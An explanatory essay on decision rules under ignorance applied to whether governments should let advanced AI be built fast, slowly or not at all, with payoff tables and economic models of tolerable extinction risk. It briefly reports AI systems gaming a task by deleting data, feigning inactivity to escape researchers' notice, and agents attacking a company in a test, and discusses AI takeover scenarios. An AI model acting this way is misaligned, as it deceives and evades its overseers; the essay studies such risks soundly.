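# Decision rules under ignorance and the AI policies they recommend

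## Choosing when probabilities are missing

A decision rule under ignorance is a procedure for choosing among options when the decision maker can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Economists and statisticians developed the best-known rules in the 1940s and 1950s, and later scholars applied them to nuclear power, climate change and genetically modified crops. Advanced AI is a newer case. Some of the people who build it expect it to cure most major diseases within a decade, while others warn that it could kill everyone. Governments have to decide whether to let companies build it quickly, make them build it slowly or forbid them to build it at all.

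When probabilities are available, the usual method is to compare expected values. This means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the products for each option and choosing the option with the highest total. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 lives then counts as a loss of 20 lives, which a regulator can weigh against the cost of preventing it. Without a probability, the regulator cannot make this calculation.

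Decision theorists describe such a choice in terms of options, states and payoffs. An *option* is a policy available to the decision maker. A *state* is a way the world might be that she does not control. For instance, very capable AI systems might be easy to keep in check in one state and hard in another. A *payoff* is the numerical value of an option's outcome in a given state. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write the payoff as w(c, s), the welfare that results from choosing c when the state is s. The decision maker wants the option that maximises w in the true state, but she does not know which state that is.

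Some options can be compared without probabilities. Option d *dominates* option c if d does at least as well in every state and better in some: w(d, s) ≥ w(c, s) for all s, with a strict inequality for at least one. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus among researchers that a decision maker should discard dominated options. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) in effect gives an example, a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The benefits exceed the cost at every point in that range, so the choice doesn't depend on where the true figure lies. Dominance cannot settle the choice when the ranges of costs and benefits overlap. If a technology's costs and its benefits might each lie anywhere between zero and $900 billion, neither permitting it nor banning it is better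 in every state. Dominitz and Manski see no single best way to choose among undominated options, only ways that are more or less reasonable.

### Risk, ambiguity, ignorance and unawareness

Under *risk*, the decision maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a casino does at roulette. Under *ambiguity*, she knows only that the probabilities lie within some range or set. For example, she may know that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10% but have no evidence favouring any figure in that range. Under *ignorance*, she knows the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Under *unawareness*, no one has thought of some of the relevant outcomes, so the list of states is incomplete.

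In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight objected that people used the word "risk" both for quantities they could measure and for something quite different. Many writers now call ignorance *Knightian uncertainty* after him. For his contemporary John Maynard Keynes, roulette was not uncertain in this sense and the weather was only moderately so, but there was no scientific basis for assigning any probability to the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. Knight was concerned with missing probabilities, while Keynes came to think more about how little evidence might support a judgement. The difference matters for AI, where figures are plentiful but the evidence behind them is thin. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but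 hardly anyone would act on it.

Sunstein treats the cases between risk and ignorance as a continuum. He calls uncertainty *bounded* when the probability lies within a known band, which is ambiguity, and *pure* when there is no band, which is ignorance (though he uses the word "ignorance" for unawareness). A probability known to lie between 1.99% and 2% is practically risk, while one that could be anything from 1% to 99% is close to ignorance. He thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, where agencies can usually count past accidents or at least narrow the band, but he adds that exotic cases do arise and that people are living with some of them now.

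A problem can also move along this continuum as evidence comes in, which is one reason to wait. Until 2023, the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis invited agencies that lacked data to consider deferring a decision, but warned that delay has its own costs. Unawareness is the hardest condition to treat, because a rule that works from a list of states cannot weigh a state missing from the list. Dominitz and Manski therefore confine decision theory to "known unknowns".

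### Whether advanced AI leaves anyone with probabilities

According to Sunstein, probabilities may be missing because an event is novel or cannot be repeated, because the parts of a system interact unpredictably, or because there are too many causes to trace. Advanced AI plausibly fits all of these descriptions. Nobody has yet built a system that outperforms humans at every cognitive task, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often such systems fail. Sunstein asks whether the probability that AI produces horrific harm in the next fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Frequentists, who derive probabilities from observed frequencies, have no data with which to answer. He doubts that Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it in the light of evidence, have any better basis for an answer.

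Expert estimates differ widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions) put it at 0.38%. Both groups answered the same question, and most of the gap remained after months of discussion. These estimates predate the AI systems of 2026 and may understate present concern.

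Individual statements from 2026 are even further apart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research organisation that has warned about AI for two decades, says in its *Summary* (2026) of a proposed international agreement that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". In September an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* attributes the figure to a researcher who had just resigned, while the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny's *Možná je nutné začít brzdit rozvoj umělé inteligence* attributes it to a colleague responding to him. The same month, President Donald Trump said that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not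 yield to an AI slowdown*.

Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. MIRI's claim applies only if someone builds the system, and the 10% estimate covers only ten years. Good grounds for a probability may still exist, since one of these people may be right. But a government that cannot tell who is right faces a range from well under 1% to more than half, which puts it near the ignorance end of Sunstein's continuum.

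Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty because we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On this view, a government that permits or bans advanced AI is acting on some probability of catastrophe, whether or not it states one.

### A worked table

The table below reduces the choice to three options and three states. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

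| Option | Safe by default | Safe only if built slowly | Unsafe however built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Build slowly | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Ban | 30 | 30 | 30 |

On this scale, 0 is human extinction and 100 is the best future that advanced AI could bring. Building fast scores 100 if AI is safe by default and 0 otherwise. Building slowly scores 80 if AI is safe by default or if safety merely takes time, because the benefits come later and some people miss them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a personal example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. A ban scores 30 in every state, the value of a future that goes on without the most powerful AI.

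In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology. The table allows for this. Its states describe only how difficult safety is, which nobody chooses, and the outcome depends on both that difficulty and the option chosen. In the middle column, the same world ends in extinction or in a future worth 80, depending on how fast people build.

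No option dominates another. Building fast beats building slowly by 100 to 80 if AI is safe by default, but loses by 80 to 0 if AI is safe only when built slowly. Building fast beats a ban only if AI is safe by default. Building slowly beats a ban by 80 to 30 unless AI is unsafe however it is built, in which case it loses by 30 to 0.

Either of two changes to the assumptions would overturn this result. If delay had no downside, building slowly would score 100 in the first column and dominate building fast. If somebody broke the ban in the world where AI is unsafe however it is built, the ban would score 0 there and building slowly would dominate it. Much of the practical debate about the downsides of delay and whether a ban could hold is therefore, in effect, about whether one of the options can be ruled out before applying any contested rule.

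### Who argues for each option

Building fast is closest to the US government's position. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. In November he told leaders at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose anything meant to "control and stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. He also said that its bad elements need careful management, and David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, does not object to a company slowing down voluntarily. The government therefore opposes an imposed slowdown but not every precaution.

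Trump's case rests partly on likelihood. He says the feared outcomes will not happen, which in the table means the true state is "safe by default". The rest of his case is about China, and the table has no state in which a rival builds first.

Amodei's September essay is the clearest statement of the case for building slowly. He wants AI companies to slow the rate at which their models become more capable, without halting training, and he believes that even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Two things had changed his mind: AI systems were beginning to speed up the development of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In the November sequel, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states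 would build it first, and his belief that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. His argument relies on the middle column and on the right-hand column being improbable.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, makes a more modest request. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Its reasoning is the closest of any here to an argument from ignorance. It says that it is hard to predict how much automated research will accelerate progress, that there is a "real risk" of losing control, and that society may therefore need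 the option to buy time. This argument doesn't require a probability of disaster. The request would make building slowly an available option without choosing it now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They have also published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to show how governments could prevent anyone from building it, and MIRI's governance researchers published a fuller model agreement in November 2025. Both proposals rest on a claim about probability, that present methods would probably lead to catastrophe. This claim is weaker than the right-hand column, because it allows that someone might later discover safer methods. Andrea Miotti, of the campaign group ControlAI, goes further. His *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must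 ban it* argues that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction, which amounts to denying that the middle column is a realistic possibility. His ban would cover superintelligence and leave other AI development alone, so a supporter might well put its payoff above 30.

Most of these advocates do not think they are ignorant. Each is fairly confident about which column is the true one, or at least about which can be set aside. A legislator who hears them all and has no good way to decide between them is deciding under ignorance, and the rules without probabilities are most useful to someone in that position.

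### Payoffs that differ in size

To check the table for dominance, we need to know only how the outcomes rank, such as that 80 is better than 30, and not how much better one is than another. Most rules for choosing among undominated options also need the sizes of the gaps between payoffs, because they subtract or average them. If both 80s became 31, the ranking would stay the same and there would still be no dominance, but building slowly would offer almost no gain over a ban while still ending in extinction if AI is unsafe however it is built. A rule that uses the sizes of the gaps could then recommend a different option.

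Sunstein compares an option whose payoffs range from −5 to 10 with one whose payoffs range from −6 to 15. Someone who looks only at the worst cases chooses the first. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial or a matter of life and death, and on how much the difference between 10 and 15 is worth.

Payoffs whose differences can be compared in this way are called *cardinal*, and payoffs that give only an order are *ordinal*. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied the standard way of giving cardinal payoffs a meaning, using imaginary lotteries. A score of 30 for a ban means that the decision maker would be indifferent between the future under a ban and a lottery with a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction. A score of 80 for successful slow building means being indifferent between that and an 80% chance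 of the best future with a 20% chance of extinction. Many people would refuse both gambles, and anyone who prefers the safer future to the gamble has to give that future a higher score. The percentages in these lotteries only measure how much the outcomes matter to the decision maker, and are not estimates of how likely each state of the world is.

Not everyone will be able to answer such questions. Sunstein thinks that regulators can usually produce rough cardinal rankings, but he allows that it may be hard to compare the loss from a catastrophe such as a pandemic with the expense of preventing it. Extinction is even harder to put on the same scale as delayed cures or forgone wealth. A decision maker who can only rank the outcomes, with extinction as the worst, can compare the worst cases of the three options, but she can't calculate an average or a regret, which is the gap between the payoff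 she gets and the best one available in the same state.

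## Assigning equal or best-guess probabilities

The simplest response to missing probabilities is to assign some and then compare expected values as usual. A decision maker with no evidence about the states can give each the same probability, and one with a little evidence can use her best guess.

### Equal probabilities

The *principle of insufficient reason* is the rule of treating every state as equally likely when nothing suggests that one is likelier than another. Decision theorists usually credit it to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who defined probability two centuries ago as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones. With three states, each has a probability of one third, so an option's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs. In the worked table, building fast averages 33.3, building slowly 53.3 and a ban 30, so the principle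 favours building slowly.

The principle gives every state some weight, so a decision maker who follows it never picks a dominated option. But she needs cardinal payoffs, because their sizes affect her choice. If both 80s were 31, building slowly would average only 20.7 and building fast would win.

The larger difficulty is that the averages depend on how she divides up the possibilities. "Unsafe however built" covers many failures. An AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended, acquire bad goals later, cause side effects that nobody foresees, or break down after people have come to depend on it. If she gives each of these its own column, there are six states instead of three, and a ban has the highest average. If she instead divides "safe by default" into five kinds of success, there are seven states, and building fast has the highest average.

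| Option | Original three states | "Unsafe however built" split into four | "Safe by default" split into five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build fast | 33.3 | 16.7 | **71.4** |
| Build slowly | **53.3** | 26.7 | 68.6 |
| Ban | 30 | **30** | 30 |

She knows the same things about AI in each column of this table, but splitting the failures raises their combined probability from one third to two thirds. Building slowly beats a ban only when that probability is below 62.5%, because a 37.5% chance of 80 has an expected value of 30, the same as a ban.

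Equal probabilities also give different results in the scenarios of *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), which describes the future as a tree with four forks. Transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, either arrives or does not. If it arrives, it may or may not take over the main decisions. If it takes over, its goals may or may not match human flourishing, and if they match at first, they may or may not stay correctable as circumstances change. One of the paper's illustrative rows, "Radically Agnostic", puts a 50% chance on each fork, which makes the probability of catastrophe 19%. But two of the tree's five end points are catastrophes, so assigning equal probabilities to the end points makes it 40%.

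Sunstein rejects the principle as "essentially arbitrary". He points out that the decision maker, by hypothesis, has no reason to believe that the states are equally likely, so assuming that they are is no better than making a very different assumption. He notes some survey evidence that people do follow the principle, but does not see it as an argument that they should.

The best defence is that the principle applies only where the evidence bears equally on each state. Someone who thought the three original columns evenly balanced would divide the original third for failure among its four kinds, giving each one twelfth, rather than treat each kind as being as likely as "safe by default" merely because it was listed separately. Building slowly would still rank first. A defender can also merge columns whose payoffs are identical. In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor included a version of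 this idea among his axioms for decision rules, requiring that adding a duplicate column not change the ranking of options.

Merging columns works only if they are identical. Some failures might kill everyone, while others might leave people alive but permanently powerless. If the four failures scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, there would be nothing to merge, and a ban would win again by 30 to 27.7. Asking for balanced evidence is more promising, but it requires judging that the evidence for three descriptions of the world is balanced, which is already a judgement about likelihood. That judgement is easy for a coin because its two sides are alike, but "safe by default" and "unsafe however built" are not alike in that way. People who have studied the question mostly do not regard them as balanced, so the principle is least helpful in hard cases like this one.

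### Whether choices reveal probabilities

Savage and Friedman would deny that she ever lacked probabilities. Savage argued in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that we can infer people's probabilities from their choices. Suppose an official can win a prize either if AI turns out to be safe when companies build it slowly, or if she draws a red ball from an urn whose contents she knows. She prefers the urn when 60% of its balls are red and the bet on AI when only 40% are. Her probability that AI is safe when built slowly must then lie between 40% and 60%, and more choices like these will narrow the range.

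Savage proved that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, there is exactly one assignment of probabilities under which all her choices maximise expected payoff. One condition is that she doesn't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Another is that when two options have the same payoff in some state, that state doesn't affect her choice between them.

By this argument, each policy choice in the worked table implies a belief about the probabilities. An official who bans AI rather than having it built slowly acts as if the probability of "unsafe however built" were above 62.5%. One who prefers building fast to building slowly acts as if "safe by default" were more than four times as likely as "safe only if built slowly". The economists Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley, whom Sunstein quotes, called Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty "sterile" on similar grounds.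 They argued that nobody ever knows the true objective probabilities, so every decision maker faces what Knight called uncertainty, and that degrees of belief are a workable way to cope with it.

A legislator who declines to state a probability of catastrophe still votes, and her vote may make sense only at a probability she would find absurd if she saw it written down. If her votes on a ban and on funding for safety research imply very different probabilities, she should probably reconsider at least one of them.

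In reply, Sunstein grants that choices can reveal subjective probabilities, but he says Knight was concerned with objective ones. An observer could work out subjective probabilities from the decisions Sunstein's two Labrador retrievers make about cars, strangers and mysterious noises, but he argues that it does not follow that the dogs never face uncertainty. He also imagines an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. A person can decide whether to draw, but nobody can learn from her decision how many of the balls are blue. Elster wrote that, from the fact that someone can always elicit subjective probabilities, "we should not conclude that one ought rationally to act upon them".

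The disagreement is partly about whether the probabilities are meant to describe choices or guide them. Savage's result is hard to fault as a description of someone who has already chosen, but as advice it seems to come too late, because a legislator still deciding between a ban and slow building has made no choice from which to work out her probability. A follower of Savage can answer that she should settle simple questions first, like the one about red balls, and apply the resulting probability to the hard question. People use probabilities this way in insurance, where the simple questions have well-founded answers. Answers about AI are less stable. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median probability of disaster doubled from one wording to another, which is enough to reverse some of the recommendations below.

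Keynes wrote that the need to decide makes practical people behave as if they had done the calculation, even when they lack the knowledge to do it. They habitually assume that the future will resemble the recent past, that current prices and opinions already reflect what is coming, and that the majority is better informed than they are. Keynes thought such techniques "liable to collapse". Sunstein applies the first assumption to AI, noting that someone might conclude AI will not cause horrific harm because earlier technologies have not.

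Sunstein himself suggests that regulators who cannot assign a probability might assign probabilities to probabilities. For someone who maximises expected value, this reduces to a single best guess. If she finds a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance equally credible, she must act as if the chance were 30.5%, because only the average of the two figures affects her decision, not how far apart they are.

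### Jones on how much risk is worth taking

Economists who model advanced AI have mostly used precise probabilities. Instead of guessing the probability of extinction, however, they have often asked how high it could be before AI stopped being worth building. The best-known calculation is in Charles I. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and death has a value of zero.

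Society should then run the AI for another year if the gain exceeds the expected loss. The gain is the extra growth, 10% of a year's consumption. The expected loss is the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life. American safety regulators' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times an average person's annual consumption. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, so society should keep running the AI. As people become richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop when it is worth ten times consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

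How long society should run the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. Consumption must grow 55-fold to reach that point, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit. People today are at 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of consumption could take them past 7. Society should then stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% total risk in return for 57% more consumption.

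A fuller model treats building AI as a one-time decision with a one-time risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction at which building AI is still worthwhile, with and without the assumption that AI also halves the death rate, which would raise the average lifespan to about 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
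|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The ceiling explains why even infinite consumption justifies so little risk when γ is 2. Going from 6 to 7 would justify at most a one-in-seven risk, and ordinary growth would eventually bring much of that gain anyway, which halves the figure to 7.1%. The ceiling doesn't limit the gains from longer lives. Jones describes a lower death rate as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern whether people are alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom builds on a related idea in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

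These results also show how much the worked table depends on the payoff of a ban. If a successful AI scores 100 and extinction 0, a society that will accept a risk of at most 7.1% must value a future without AI at about 93 rather than 30. With equal probabilities, a ban would then beat both kinds of building, since neither can average more than 66.7. With γ close to 1 and infinite consumption possible, a future without AI scores only about 7.

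Concern for future generations can raise or lower the tolerable risk. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, putting more weight on the future lowers the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%, because all those future people would live longer. Part of this increase comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate fixed. But he finds that a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50% even if the number of births never changed and lives only doubled in length. He acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of everyone dying as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would disagree, and their tolerable risks would be lower.

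Jones (2025) repeated the main findings in a set of slides and wondered whether entrepreneurs might not be very risk averse. In an extension of Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* written for people in the effective altruism movement, Tom Houlden assumes that the economy grows by 2% a year even when the AI is off. In one case this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15, and in another it makes any use of AI a mistake. Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause usually reduces welfare because it delays the benefits, but it helps when extra consumption loses value slowly and either the risk falls to 0.9% or society discounts the future little. In August 2025 Houlden reported a code error in a separate calculation of the best pause length. With the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in some cases, so the original table is a poor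 basis for arguing against them.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He assumes a 1% existential risk over about a decade, supposes that spending could remove half of it, and ignores the welfare of future generations. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. It is still 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and at least 1% in most of his scenarios, though spending nothing is best if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. This conclusion is more robust than any verdict on whether to build AI, since halving the probability roughly halves the recommended spending without reversing the advice.

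### When a planner would rather not build

Growiec and Prettner also ask whether to build AI, but they consider several kinds of catastrophe. They imagine a benevolent planner who compares a future of 1.75% annual growth under human control with one in which AI takes over and the economy grows by 5% to 40% a year. If the AI's goals are wrong from the start, everyone dies immediately. How much of that risk the planner would accept depends heavily on her risk aversion, θ, which plays the same part as Jones's γ. With 30% growth and welfare discounted at 3% a year, she would accept any risk short of certain extinction if θ were 0.7, but only up to 45% if it were 1, 0.28% if it were 1.5 and about 0.001% if it were 2. The paper's text gives the figure for 1.5 as 0.0028%, apparently by mistake, since its table has the proportion 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

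They also calculate how many years of extraordinary growth the planner would need before certain extinction to choose AI over a future without it. She would need at least 42 years with a coefficient of 1 and at least 196 years with a coefficient of 1.5. If the danger instead rises as the economy grows, a planner with a coefficient of 1.5 or 2 would essentially never choose the AI future. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies heavy spending on safety, and that a planner who cannot remove the risk may prefer not to develop transformative AI.

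The smallest of these figures depend on more than risk aversion. Under the paper's formulas, they also require present consumption to be about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption. Jones uses six years, based on regulators' figures. Using Jones's value in the same comparison would raise the tolerable risk from 0.001% to roughly 8%. The paper's case for refusing AI at almost any risk therefore depends heavily on how it values life, and Jones's less extreme results are a better guide for a reader who accepts the regulators' figures.

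Expert estimates fall on both sides of these thresholds. In Jones's case with γ at 2, 10% growth and no change in the death rate, the tolerable risk is 4.9%. A planner who trusted the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would build, while one who trusted the AI researchers' median of 5% or 10% would build only if she also expected AI to halve the death rate. The comparison is rough, because the experts were not estimating the risk of a particular decision to build. Still, it shows that even with a precise probability, the decision depends on contested figures for the value of wealth and of longer lives.

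It is also unclear whose risk aversion should count. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may have evolved to fear dangers that threaten everyone at once more than equal dangers that threaten only themselves. But the decision may fall to a few heads of AI companies, who seem, from their careers, unusually willing to take risks and may feel that their competitors leave them no choice.

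## Maximin and the best worst case

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst payoff is highest, which is the c that maximises the minimum of w(c, s) over all states s. The rule ignores every payoff except the worst one for each option. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1940s, drawing on game theory, where a player whose opponent profits from her losses should expect the most damaging reply. The state of the world is not an opponent, so using maximin to choose a policy needs some other defence.

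In the worked table, the worst payoffs are 0 for building fast, 0 for building slowly and 30 for a ban, so maximin favours a ban. It would still favour a ban if the ban were worth 1 instead of 30 and building slowly were worth 100 in both states where it succeeds, because maximin compares only the lowest payoff in each row.

This narrowness has two advantages. The decision maker only has to rank the outcomes, and she avoids the problem with assigning equal probabilities, because splitting "unsafe however built" into four columns of zeros doesn't change the lowest number in any row.

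But maximin often produces ties. If no government is willing to ban AI, the two remaining options both have a worst payoff of 0, so maximin ranks them equally, even though building slowly avoids extinction in one more state. A refinement called *leximin* breaks ties by comparing the second-worst payoffs, then the third-worst, and so on. Here it favors building slowly, by 80 to 0.

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

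Few of its defenders recommend maximin for every choice. The political philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where people choose the principles of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. In passages that Sunstein quotes, Rawls calls it an "unusual rule" and a "rule of thumb" for special circumstances. Three conditions make it reasonable:

- **Missing probabilities.** The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
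- **Small gains.** She cares very little, if at all, about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
- **Intolerable outcomes.** The options she rejects could end in ways that she can hardly accept.

Someone in this position could lose a great deal by gambling but can gain almost nothing. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all the conditions hold to the highest degree, and he designed his imagined choice of principles so that they would.

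In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to repair the *precautionary principle*, which holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before guarding against serious harm. Under his "core" version, they should take precautions against the worst case whenever Rawls's conditions hold. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B. Sunstein points out that A might be better if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, but without such a figure, an extra $50 is a poor reason to risk death.

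The example is persuasive because option A offers a gain of only $100. If A instead offered a cure for the chooser's fatal illness, B would look much less attractive, but maximin would still select it.

Gardiner also limited his principle to "realistic" outcomes, so that only credible threats count. Without this limit, anyone could block any policy by imagining a disaster that might follow from it. Other writers on precaution set similar limits. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, Henry Shue calls his an "anti-paranoia requirement", and others use the term *de minimis*, from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

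Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met all the conditions. He argued that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions, so precaution would give up only comparatively unimportant gains. Elster defended maximin for nuclear power on similar grounds, provided the alternatives had equally good best outcomes. Sunstein thinks the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date, which is a warning to anyone applying the rule to a technology in its early years. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's approach, arguing that a handful of separate practices used in navigation fit our intuitions about precaution better than one principle does.

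### Which dangers are realistic

Advanced AI nearly meets the condition that probabilities are missing, since estimates of them differ so widely. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the problem is more than a shortage of data, because nobody can conceive of some of the relevant events. This is a problem for maximin too, since the true worst case may not be among the outcomes considered.

Extinction is an intolerable outcome, but whether it belongs in the calculation depends on Gardiner's realism requirement. In the worked table, that requirement determines which option maximin recommends. The next table gives each option's worst payoff when the decision maker sets aside the states she considers unrealistic.

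| States treated as realistic | Build fast | Build slowly | Ban | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 0 | 30 | Ban |
| "Safe by default" and "safe only if built slowly" | 0 | 80 | 30 | Build slowly |
| "Safe by default" only | 100 | 80 | 30 | Build fast |

People on every side of the policy debate could therefore accept maximin and still disagree. Trump, who says the feared outcomes will not happen, would be in the bottom row. Amodei would be in the middle row if he thought "unsafe however built" too unlikely to consider, which is a stronger claim than calling it improbable. MIRI would be in the top row.

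Sunstein finds this puzzling, because calling an outcome unrealistic seems to require some knowledge of its probability. He suggests that Gardiner must mean that we sometimes know that certain probabilities are trivial even when we cannot measure the rest. This works for far-fetched disasters but is less helpful for "unsafe however built", where informed people's probability estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A small change in the evidence could move that state from just below the threshold to just above it, which would change the recommendation from building slowly to a ban.

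The same difficulty arises in debates about whether AI systems can suffer. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) considers the proposal that people should take low-cost measures to protect any AI with a significant probability of sentience. It objects that nobody can be confident whether a given system meets that threshold, because researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness and whether the usual signs apply to AI.

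Courts have had to decide how much evidence justifies precaution. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied the precautionary approach to activities with "plausible indications of potential risks", according to Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) offers indications of this kind for AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He describes one system that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it and another that learned to appear inactive to avoid researchers' attention. He also notes that other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

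Such precedents make it credible that AI built carelessly would be dangerous. They are weaker evidence that AI would be dangerous however carefully people built it, because a system that misbehaves under one method might behave well under another. On this evidence alone, the middle row of the table has more support than the top row. Still, many researchers take the top row seriously, so it is hard to dismiss as paranoia, and nobody has shown that a safe method exists for systems far more capable than humans.

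### Whether the gains matter

The hardest condition to meet is that the chooser cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum. This condition fails in the worked table, because moving from a ban to successful slow building gains 50 points, more than the 30 that the ban protects. Sunstein thinks it fails in reality too, because eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

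The condition would hold in some versions of the table. On Jones's figures for a risk aversion of 2, a future without AI would be worth about 93 if AI brought only unlimited wealth, leaving 7 points to gain. It would be worth only about 70 if AI also halved the death rate. Someone who mainly wants AI for consumption could fairly say that she cares little for the gains, but a patient waiting for a treatment could not.

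In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Tokson and two other law professors, Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin, respond to people who point to the lost benefits. They argue that preventing extinction may be worth giving up enormous gains, partly because human existence is already extremely valuable and partly because people will keep innovating without the most capable AI. They add that future generations could still choose to speed up. If they are right, the worked table's score of 30 for a ban is too low. Their arguments are fairly convincing if the decision maker is thinking about humanity over several centuries, but they offer little to people who will die during the delay.

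Arbel and colleagues also argue that many of the benefits bring harms. Economic growth from AI would bring unemployment and inequality, and better prediction would reduce privacy and entrench past discrimination. This lowers the score for successful AI, though cures for diseases do not seem to carry a comparable harm. Finally, they argue that there is a moral duty to take the safer route, because extinction would end everything that earlier generations worked for. A decision maker who accepts that no gain could justify a real risk of extinction would score a ban at almost 100 on the scale described earlier, so the condition of small gains would hold after all.

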